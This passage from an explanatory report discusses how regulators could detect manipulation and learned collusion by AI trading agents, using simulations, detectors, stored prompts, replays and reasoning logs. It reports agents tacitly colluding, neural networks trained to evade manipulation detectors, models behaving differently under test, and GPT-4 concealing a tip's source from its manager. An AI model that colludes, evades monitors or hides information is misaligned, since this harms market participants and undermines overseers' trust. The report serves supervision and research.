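|---|---|---|---|---|
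| Competing | 4 | $8 | $4 | $16 |
| Colluding | 3 | $6 | $6 | $18 |

Both traders make more money if they both buy less. But if one buys 3 units, the other can make $20.25 by buying 4.5, which leaves the first with $13.50. Economists have generally expected human traders to need some communication to resist this temptation.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two learning programs in this position. Each program kept a table with a score for each combination of situation and order size, and adjusted a score slightly after each trade, a method called Q-learning. Its inputs were the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, and it couldn't communicate with the other program. The market also included a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and investors who didn't react to information about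 the asset's value.

When there was little random trading, the programs got about 75% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have given them, and earned roughly 10% more than competing traders would have. The two figures are consistent because, in the example above, 75% of the way from $16 to $18 is $17.50, or about 9% more than $16.

To find out what sustained the collusion, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. In the next period both programs traded aggressively, which cost them both money, before gradually returning to cautious trading. The threat of this response made it unprofitable for either program to abandon cautious trading. When the researchers stopped showing the programs the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

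In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs still earned extra profits, but neither reacted when the other traded more aggressively. They had become cautious through bad luck. Suppose, for illustration, that aggressive trading earns $16 on average and cautious trading earns $15. A few unlucky trades lower the program's estimate for aggressive trading to $14, so it switches to cautious trading and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Good luck doesn't cause a similar lasting error, because a program that overrates aggressive trading keeps using it and soon learns its real value.

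A regulator can't force a trader in a real market to deviate from collusion. In the example, the record would show only that both accounts bought 3 units. Two competing traders would do the same if the asset were worth $9 more than its price instead of $12. To distinguish collusion from competition, an analyst needs to know what the traders knew about the asset's value.

Unexpected orders from other traders could provide a natural test for collusion. In the simulations with little random trading, a large enough shock from such orders made both programs trade aggressively in the next period, and the response was about the same size whether the shock was moderate or very large. An analyst could look for that pattern in an audit trail. But real traders have many reasons to trade after a price surprise, and the test would miss collusion that comes from bad luck, because that kind involves no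 reaction to shocks. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that the machines come to behave in a way that is hard to detect.

Reward inference could mislead here too, because these programs maximised plain profit but their caution would look like a dislike of risk. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, cited several other studies in which such programs preferred safer choices. An analyst who correctly identified profit as the objective would still not know whether the programs were colluding, since competing programs have the same objective.

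### Planning agents and trend followers

In more recent work by the same researchers, covered in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), the programs can plan ahead, and the market also includes trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes how the planning programs learn to jointly push the price too far and then sell to the trend followers.

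Coordinating on a bubble should be harder than ordinary collusion. Once the price is very high, each program has an incentive to sell before the other does. If the bubble never grows large, the programs have little opportunity to punish the one that ended it. They still learned to coordinate without communicating when trend following was strong. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the simpler programs, which only react to past results, did not.

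The pattern is difficult to identify from trades because it starts with a real increase in the asset's value. A trader who correctly expected good news would also buy early and sell after the price rose. An investigator would have to show that the early buying went beyond what the news justified, or that the same accounts repeatedly bought and sold together. Even accounts that trade together might share a model or a source of information without coordinating.

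### What the simulations leave in doubt

The programs that learned to collude needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. If they made one decision every millisecond in a 6.5-hour trading day, the shortest run would take less than a day and the longest about eight and a half years. At one decision a second, the runs would take from about three years to about 8,500 years.

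Dou and colleagues waited until no strategy had changed for a million periods, so the programs may well have begun to collude earlier. Firms could also train their programs in simulations, but they would have to simulate their rivals as well, and the collusion might break down when the programs traded against real ones.

Yang asks whether traders train programs offline for so long, and whether they have enough data to do it. He also points out that market conditions probably vary a great deal between trading periods. These seem to be the most serious doubts about the results, since a program that has to keep relearning the market may never settle into a stable pattern with its rivals.

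The simulated rivals also used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary. Real accounts could be similarly alike, because thousands of them can run on one language model. But the simulated rivals learned from each trade by updating a small table of scores, and a language model doesn't, so the results don't show that such accounts would collude.

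Goldstein is more confident that the findings apply to real markets. He argues that people may behave differently because they are aware of being in an experiment, which can't happen with algorithms. That removes one common objection to laboratory studies, but the algorithms may still behave differently in a real market because the market is different.

Trading data can't currently settle the matter. Goldstein notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. The European algorithm identifiers wouldn't fill this gap, because they don't record how a program learns. The simulations are good evidence that unplanned collusion is possible, but only weak evidence about how common it is.

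### Classifiers that go out of date

A classifier learns how different kinds of trader behaved in the past, so its accuracy should fall if traders change, but direct measurements of this decline are hard to find. A proper test would train a classifier on one year's accounts and check it against confirmed labels in each later month. The E-mini study that distinguished ten accounts covered only one month, which is too short for such a test.

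Two findings offer indirect evidence on how inference holds up when traders adapt. Most high-volume E-mini accounts changed trader type within four weeks, though they didn't necessarily change strategy. The classifier that identified language models from their web browsing failed on unfamiliar harnesses. That failure involved a new harness rather than the passage of time, but it is relevant because an owner can replace a harness in an afternoon.

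The neural network in Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* missed only one of roughly 17,000 test examples from the spoofing program it had trained on. Its scores for unfamiliar spoofers fell short of near-certainty, averaging 0.842 for a second hand-written program and 0.755 for an agent that learned spoofing on its own. These averages aren't detection rates, and the learning agent may not have been spoofing all the time.

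Alerts can also change when the traders don't. *TradeGauntlet*, the study of controls on trading agents, replayed a set of fixed strategies on real price movements. These strategies had set off no alerts in a calm simulated market. On the real price movements, with no limits on their orders, they set off alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 trading periods, depending on market conditions. A surveillance team seeing this jump might wrongly conclude that its traders had changed their behaviour.

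Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it requires recent examples with reliable labels, and enforcement cases are often too old. For example, a classifier trained on the Lebental case would learn what a spoofer did seven years earlier, before most of today's trading agents existed.

Inference may become less accurate suddenly when agents use a language model. If the supplier replaces a widely used model, thousands of accounts could start trading differently on the same day. That would make a classifier less accurate but help an investigator, because accounts that change together on that date probably share the model. It would be sensible to record when important models change and look for accounts whose trading shifts on those dates.

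### A game between detector and trader

So far, the traders have changed for reasons unrelated to detection. If a detector leads to fines or blocked orders, traders also have a reason to change in ways that make it less effective.

Suppose a manipulator can use a familiar strategy that earns $1,000 a day or an altered one that earns $400. The penalty for being caught is $30,000. The regulator has two detectors but can run only one on any given day, because running both would produce too many false alarms. Detector A has a 5% daily chance of catching the familiar strategy and a 1% chance of catching the altered one. For detector B, the chances are 2% and 3%. These are all invented figures, and they give the manipulator the following expected daily profits:

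| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar strategy | −$500 | +$400 |
| Altered strategy | +$100 | −$500 |

If the regulator always uses detector A, the manipulator should use the altered strategy. If the regulator then switches permanently to B, the familiar strategy becomes profitable again, so each detector would look successful for a while and then fail.

The regulator can do better by choosing the detector at random each day, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. Both strategies then lose an average of $140 a day, so manipulation is unprofitable. This works only if the manipulator can't tell which detector is running. The regulator must also have thought of the altered strategy, which is a much harder condition to meet.

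Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman built an automated version of the contest between manipulators and detectors in *Market Manipulation: An Adversarial Learning Framework for Detection and Evasion* (2020). They trained one neural network to make manipulative orders resemble ordinary trading and another to tell the two apart. They then used a market simulation to test whether the altered orders still affected prices. This test matters because a detector that catches no one can still help if it forces manipulators to use less effective strategies.

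The two networks can also generate new examples of manipulation for training detectors, which would help with the shortage of recent cases. But Wang and Wellman used simulated orders, and a detector that does well against one simulated opponent may rely on patterns specific to that opponent.

A firm can start this contest without meaning to deceive anyone. Byrd recommends that firms use several detectors during training to guide their agents away from manipulation. This is a reasonable precaution, but it rewards an agent for any behaviour that lowers the detectors' scores, including manipulation the detectors miss. If the same detectors later flag nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well. A regulator would learn more from a separate detector that wasn't used in training.

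### When zero alerts prove nothing

*TradeGauntlet* tests agents together with the controls around them. The researchers gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, lawful tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions. The models had to either buy 40 contracts cheaply or make a market without holding more than 30 contracts in either direction. They made a decision every minute for 12 minutes.

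Neither model set off any alerts while buying. When making markets, they set off alerts only by trading with themselves, which happened when a new order matched one of their own waiting orders. The table shows how many market-making sessions had an alert:

| Model and instructions | Without order limits | With order limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet, with a reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
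| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 240 |
| Haiku, with a reminder about conduct | 1 of 120 | 0 of 240 |

These trades would look like wash trading in an audit trail, but the models had no apparent reason to fake activity. More likely, they updated their quotes carelessly.

The order limits rejected any order that would have traded with the same account, so no alert was possible. The last column would therefore show zeros whether or not the models had become more careful. Sonnet attempted such trades 16 times with the limits in place, and a regulator who saw only the orders that reached the market would have missed all 16.

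The same problem affected one of the study's spoofing alerts. If other traders normally offered 10 contracts at the best price, the strictest standard limit would cap an account at 20 contracts waiting on one side of the book, but the alert would require at least 30. No agent under that limit could trigger the alert, whatever its objective. Before treating a lack of alerts as good news, a supervisor should check whether the controls would have allowed one.

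The limits also reduced Sonnet's completed market-making trades by about 15%, mostly because it would otherwise have quoted at more prices than they allowed. The reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts without a detectable effect on its trading. For Haiku, which rarely traded with itself anyway, the reminder reduced trading and had no detectable benefit.

The researchers also tested strategies optimised by a computer search. These strategies escaped the fixed rules but not a detector trained on examples. That detector had trained on strategies of the same general kind, so its perfect record doesn't show that it would catch other kinds.

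The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. If each session represented 12 minutes of a normal trading day, that firm would set off about five false alarms a day. The detector flagged none of the 400 sessions by other legitimate traders, so its overall false alarm rate was 3%. But if large market makers accounted for half of the legitimate sessions, the rate would rise to 7.5%, even with no change in the detector or in how each trader behaved. Using all three of the study's detectors together caught no more of the optimised strategies but raised the number of flagged market-maker sessions from 15 to 23.

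Sonnet refused all 240 requests to design a spoofing strategy that would avoid the rules. This is mildly encouraging, but the test used only one prompt and one model. It also gives little evidence about what an agent might learn if its instructions mention only profit.

### Habits and necessities

Whether a method still works after traders adapt depends largely on what they would have to give up to evade it. Some methods rely on habits that a trader can change without losing much, while others rely on features that the strategy needs to make money.

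| Method | Evidence it uses | Cost of changing that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for automation | Trading hours and speed | Low, unless the strategy depends on speed |
| Trader types | Volume and positions | Low near a cutoff, but higher for a market maker that has to limit its risk |
| Fixed spoofing rules | Size, price and timing of cancelled orders | Often low |
| Reward functions as signatures | How often an account takes each action | Probably low for an owner who can replace the software |
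| Spoofing profit tests | Whether a false order could improve the trader's price | High, because a spoofer needs that improvement |
| Wash trading networks | Links between accounts and their combined losses | Moderate, because the owner still wants the money back |
| Arbitrage tests | Purchases that together guarantee a profit | High, because the guaranteed profit is the point |

On this view, Fabre and Challet's spoofing detector has an important advantage over fixed limits, because a manipulator who escapes it by making the false order useless also gives up the profit. The detector can still be wrong if its model of prices is out of date, but new price data can correct the model without any confirmed cases of spoofing.

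Honest traders may also be able to profit from moving the price. In *TradeGauntlet*, a patient, legitimate market maker benefited more from the way its orders moved prices than any of the optimised strategies did. Evidence that a trader could profit this way therefore justifies further investigation, but is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. An investigator can combine it with evidence of habits such as quick cancellations, as long as a change in those habits doesn't automatically clear the trader.

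Learned collusion is the hardest case for either kind of method. The colluding programs could earn their extra profit only by trading less aggressively than competitors would. But to measure that difference, an analyst needs to know how aggressively the programs would have traded in competition, which depends on private information that the order record doesn't contain.

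## Evidence that could supplement the order record

An investigator who has an agent's instructions, or ideally a working copy of the agent, can answer questions that can't be answered from its orders alone. But much of what supervisors have announced in 2026 is software for searching the records they already hold.

### What supervisors are doing in late 2026

The CFTC is monitoring more with a smaller staff. Its full-time workforce fell from about 708 at the end of fiscal 2024 to about 543 a year later, according to crypto.news' *CFTC deploys AI to police crypto*. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told a House committee that the agency is building AI systems to flag fraud, manipulation and insider trading in crypto and derivatives markets. The agency has also adopted a Nasdaq surveillance platform that can generate alerts across products and trading venues, according to Markets Media's *CFTC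 enhances surveillance with Nasdaq technology*.

Alerts that cover several venues would help with cases like Lebental's, where neither the bond record nor the futures record looked suspicious alone. AI could also review a backlog of alerts far faster than analysts can. But reviewing the same orders faster won't distinguish an honest market maker from a spoofer if their cancelled orders look the same.

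*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that other agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Both could add information missing from the order record. Exposures can show that a purchase is a hedge, and messages supplied much of the proof of intent in the JPMorgan case.

In the European Union, national regulators do most of the day-to-day market surveillance, while ESMA's main role here is to draft technical standards and guide their enforcement. These standards already require firms to test their trading algorithms and to record who made each material software change, and when. The US National Futures Association, the futures industry's self-regulatory body, examines its member firms and conducts surveillance for some trading venues. Its examiners have the advantage of being able to ask a firm how an agent works before anyone has seen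 a suspicious trade.

The Bank of England is more concerned about agents acting together. In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She also said that having a human approve every action is unlikely to be realistic. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

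Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, on 26 November, says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them.

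*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of financial firms reported using agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% agents with broad autonomy. Trading isn't the main business of many of these firms, so the figures are weak evidence of how many agents are placing orders.

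The committee also thinks that agents could put markets under strain even if each one does what its owner intended. A central bank worried about a sell-off therefore can't stop at checking individual objectives. A regulator investigating manipulation does need to know them, and several kinds of evidence could help:

| Evidence | Automated? | Strategy | Objective | Unlawful intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
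| Agent and model identifiers | Yes, if the label is honest | Groups one agent's orders | No | No |
| Stored prompts and settings | Yes | Partly | What the owner asked for | Sometimes |
| Tests in simulated markets | Already known | In the conditions tested | Partly | What the firm had been warned about |
| Replays of the same agent | Already known | Yes | Best evidence available | Indirectly |
| Reasoning logs | Yes | Partly | A lead to check | Sometimes |

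### Agent and model identifiers

Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. European order records already identify the algorithm and the client, but not the system's authority. It is also unclear whether an algorithm needs a new label when its prompt changes.

A regulator could settle the prompt question with a fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a text. Changing one word of the text changes the code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the text. Suppose an owner rewrites an agent's instructions at noon:

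| Time | Agent | Model version | Fingerprint of instructions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:58 | A417 | M6.2 | 9c41 | Buy 5 |
| 12:01 | A417 | M6.2 | e07b | Sell 40 |

The record now shows that the instructions changed, without disclosing them. An analyst can study the morning and afternoon separately instead of looking for one strategy that explains both. The fingerprint should cover the owner's instructions, the settings and the prompt template but leave out the market data, because including it would produce a new code on every turn.

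An identifier would add little data to each order, but the Consolidated Audit Trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and eight extra bytes on each would come to about 1.2 petabytes before compression. Firms would send less data if they attached a short agent code to each order and reported changes to the model or instructions separately.

Firms supply the labels themselves, which is an obvious weakness. A person who types in whatever a model recommends would probably count as a human trader, and an owner who gives an agent an ordinary brokerage login might not label it at all. A supplier may update a model without changing its name. Some agents keep notes between turns, so their behaviour can change while the fingerprint stays the same. One of the DXAP agents traded for weeks on a strategy that its owner had deleted.

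These identifiers belong in the audit trail, not the public feed. If everyone could see which model placed an order, a manipulator would know which accounts to target with a fake headline that fools that model.

### Stored prompts, settings and model versions

An agent's prompts are worth keeping for much the same reason as traders' emails. Citigroup's internal records revealed a typing error that no analysis of its orders could have found. An agent's stored instructions could likewise show that its owner told it to buy cheaply, or to place large orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them. Evidence of the second instruction would be about as useful to a prosecutor as Jeremiah Park's testimony was against Coscia.

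Storing an AI trading agent's prompts and answers is cheap. DX Terminal Pro called its model 7.5 million times in 21 days. If each call's prompt and answer took up 20 kilobytes, the whole run would fit in 150 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. A firm would spend much more on lawyers and on protecting clients' information than on disks.

The firm under investigation holds the evidence and could edit it, but fingerprints can help reveal edits. If the firm reported a fingerprint at the time of each change, an investigator can recalculate it from the stored text, and a mismatch means that someone altered either the text or the report. A match doesn't prove that the file is complete, because the owner may have given the agent further instructions through a message or a web page it was told to read.

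Even complete instructions describe only what the owner asked for. DXAP's list of top gainers steered its agents' purchases even though no owner mentioned it, so an investigator also needs the harness's settings. An agent told to "make as much money as you can" could trade honestly or spoof, so the investigator also has to find out how it acts on that instruction.

### Tests in simulated markets

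A firm or regulator can test an agent before it trades by putting it in a simulated market and watching its orders. In *TradeGauntlet*, this exposed Claude Sonnet 5.5's habit of trading with itself. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) introduced an open-source simulated stock market with a persistent order book, partial fills and dividends. The language models trading in it consistently followed their assigned strategies. That is mildly encouraging for testing, since an agent that ignored its strategy would be harder to predict, but an agent can follow its strategy and still carry it out unlawfully.

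The Bank of England is working on simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) compares language-model portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions. It examines how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints. It also aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike, and BIS plans to study the effects of stress and ways of shaping the agents' behaviour. The project is under way, and BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report.

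Project Logos is a sensible way to study herding. It will probably be less useful for detecting spoofing, because it deals with how managers allocate a portfolio, while spoofers work by placing and cancelling individual orders. A test for manipulation needs a full order book with other traders who react to the agent. Mizuta's profit-seeking program never learned to manipulate the market when its trades couldn't move the price.

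Passing a test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent that rarely spoofs can also pass. An agent that spoofs in 1% of sessions has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent sessions without spoofing, so a clean result can't comfortably rule out a 1% rate. If a thousand accounts each ran that agent for one session a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten sessions with spoofing every day.

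The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, and Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use. An owner can make the tests less reliable by tuning an agent to a known set of scenarios, so supervisors would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly. The tests would need to be repeated after every change of model or harness, and for a small trading firm this could easily cost more than running the agent.

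If a firm saw its agent spoof in a simulation and deployed it anyway, the test report is also good evidence of what the firm knew.

### Replaying the agent under altered conditions

Replays could show what set off the rush into FEET, and an investigator with a copy of an agent can also use them to test its objective:

1. Restore the agent as it was at the time of a suspicious order, with the same model version, harness, instructions, notes, holdings and market data.
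2. Run the decision many times without changes, to see how often the agent repeats it.
3. Change one feature that should matter under one possible objective but not under the other, and run it again.
4. Repeat this for other moments, including some when the agent did nothing.

Take the account that repeatedly buys a token at $1.00 and sells it at $0.90, either because its agent trades badly or because its owner wants to move money to the buyer. The table gives invented results for two agents with this trading record, as the number of sales in 200 replays:

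| Situation in the replay | Agent A sells | Agent B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 180 | 180 |
| A stranger is bidding $0.95 | 12 | 184 |
| Owner's instructions replaced with "make a profit" | 9 | 176 |

Agent A usually refuses to sell the token to a stranger for a better price, and it avoids the loss when asked to make a profit. It can trade sensibly, so incompetence is a poor explanation for its losses. Agent B keeps selling at a loss even when its only instruction is to make a profit, so it is probably just bad at trading.

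Giving the agent a known goal, as in the last row, also measures its competence separately, which reward inference can't do.

An investigator can also use replays to create conditions they would otherwise have to wait for. For example, they can remove sell orders from the recorded book and see whether a steady buyer slows down, as a trader seeking a low price should, or buys more.

Replaying each of the 1,544 FEET purchases ten times under four conditions would take only 61,760 model calls, less than 1% of the number DX Terminal Pro made in three weeks. If an agent buys about half the time, 100 replays would measure how often it buys to within about ten percentage points.

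Getting the version of the agent that placed the orders is harder. Suppliers retire hosted models, and even a complete record of prompts can't recreate one. A reinforcement learner that updates itself every night is a different agent by the end of the month, so the firm has to save copies regularly. Rules that require firms to keep prompts would be much more useful if they also required the model to be kept available.

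A replay of a single decision can miss a plan that unfolds over an hour. To follow the plan, an investigator has to simulate the market after the first altered step, so the result again depends on how realistic the simulated traders are. Replays also can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same orders under every condition, like the two reward functions that differed only by shaping.

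Even so, this seems the most promising way to learn an agent's objective, because the investigator can choose the relevant comparison instead of hoping that the market provided it. It still wouldn't prove what the owner intended, since Agent A's owner might have given the agent a badly worded instruction and never looked at the trades.

### Logs of the model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and keeping that text costs almost nothing extra. A log in which the agent plans to place large sell orders, wait for the price to fall and then cancel the orders would be strong evidence of its strategy. A prosecutor would also want to know whether the owner had read the log.

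A reasoning log that shows no wrongdoing is much weaker evidence than one that does. Agents in the DX Terminal Pro tests justified many of their sales with rules they had invented, and GPT-4 hid the source of its tip from its manager. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what frontier models do. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a trading firm may not have the original to keep.

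A log is probably most useful for suggesting what to change in a replay. If an agent writes that it sold because of trading fees, an investigator can replay the session with fees set to zero. If the agent sells just as often, fees were not the reason.

### The dispute over source code

Trading firms and their suppliers hold most of this evidence, and the CFTC has already failed once to widen its access to it. In 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required certain automated traders to keep their source code and make it available for inspection without a subpoena, like other business records. Firms objected strongly. In 2016 the agency offered a compromise under which its commissioners would have to approve each demand for code. Opposition continued, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal and instead adopted general principles on electronic trading for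 exchanges.

The firms had serious objections. A trading program can be a firm's most valuable asset, and anyone who copies it can trade ahead of it or sell it to a competitor. The firms also doubted that the government could keep code safe. Their doubt gained support in 2017, when the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its company filing system the year before and might have traded on what they found. Critics also argued that the government should have to give a reason before it takes someone's property, and that the subpoena process exists for this purpose.

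The argument for giving regulators access to trading code without a subpoena is that a subpoena can come too late. Regulators can demand code in an investigation, but they first need grounds to open one, and by then the firm may have replaced the program many times. If firms have no duty to keep old versions, one with poor records could be better off than a careful one. Regulators may also be unable to tell from orders alone that an investigation is justified, so they may need the code before they can open one.

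The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because most of the danger to firms comes from handing over code, while much of the benefit to investigators comes from preserving it. A rule could require firms to keep every version of their code and send the regulator only a fingerprint of each. Investigators could examine the code on the firm's premises, and only for specific investigations. Firms would still face storage costs and some risk of leaks, but this would avoid the large government store of trading secrets that worried them most.

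European law is milder and lets a regulator require a firm to describe its algorithmic strategies and the limits on them. This protects the firm's code, but it relies on the firm to describe itself accurately and in useful detail. Jane Street and SEBI still disagree about which of them should explain itself first.

The old dispute is somewhat out of date for language-model agents. The harness code may show how orders reach the market and what the prompts contain, but most of the decision-making happens inside a model that the trading firm doesn't own. Giving a regulator the model would expose a far larger secret than any trading program, and few investigators could learn much by reading its billions of numbers. To replay the agent's decisions, an investigator needs only to send prompts to the right version of the model and record the answers. The supplier could allow this without handing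 over the model, although the regulator would have to trust the supplier to run the correct version or find a way to check.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Supervisors can limit some of the damage without knowing an agent's objective. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone after a sharp price move, as one did for five seconds in the E-mini in 2010. A kill switch stops one trader and usually cancels its unfilled orders. European rules already require firms to be able to cancel all such orders immediately. Breeden has raised the possibility of similar guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

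These measures work as well on a typing error as on manipulation. But stopping an agent can leave it with half a hedge, and stopping many market makers at once can remove the buyers that a falling market needs. The measures also do little against a patient manipulator who never moves prices far enough to trigger them.

A kill switch could also save an agent's instructions, notes and model version before shutting it down. Investigators could then replay the agent's last decisions instead of inferring them from its orders.
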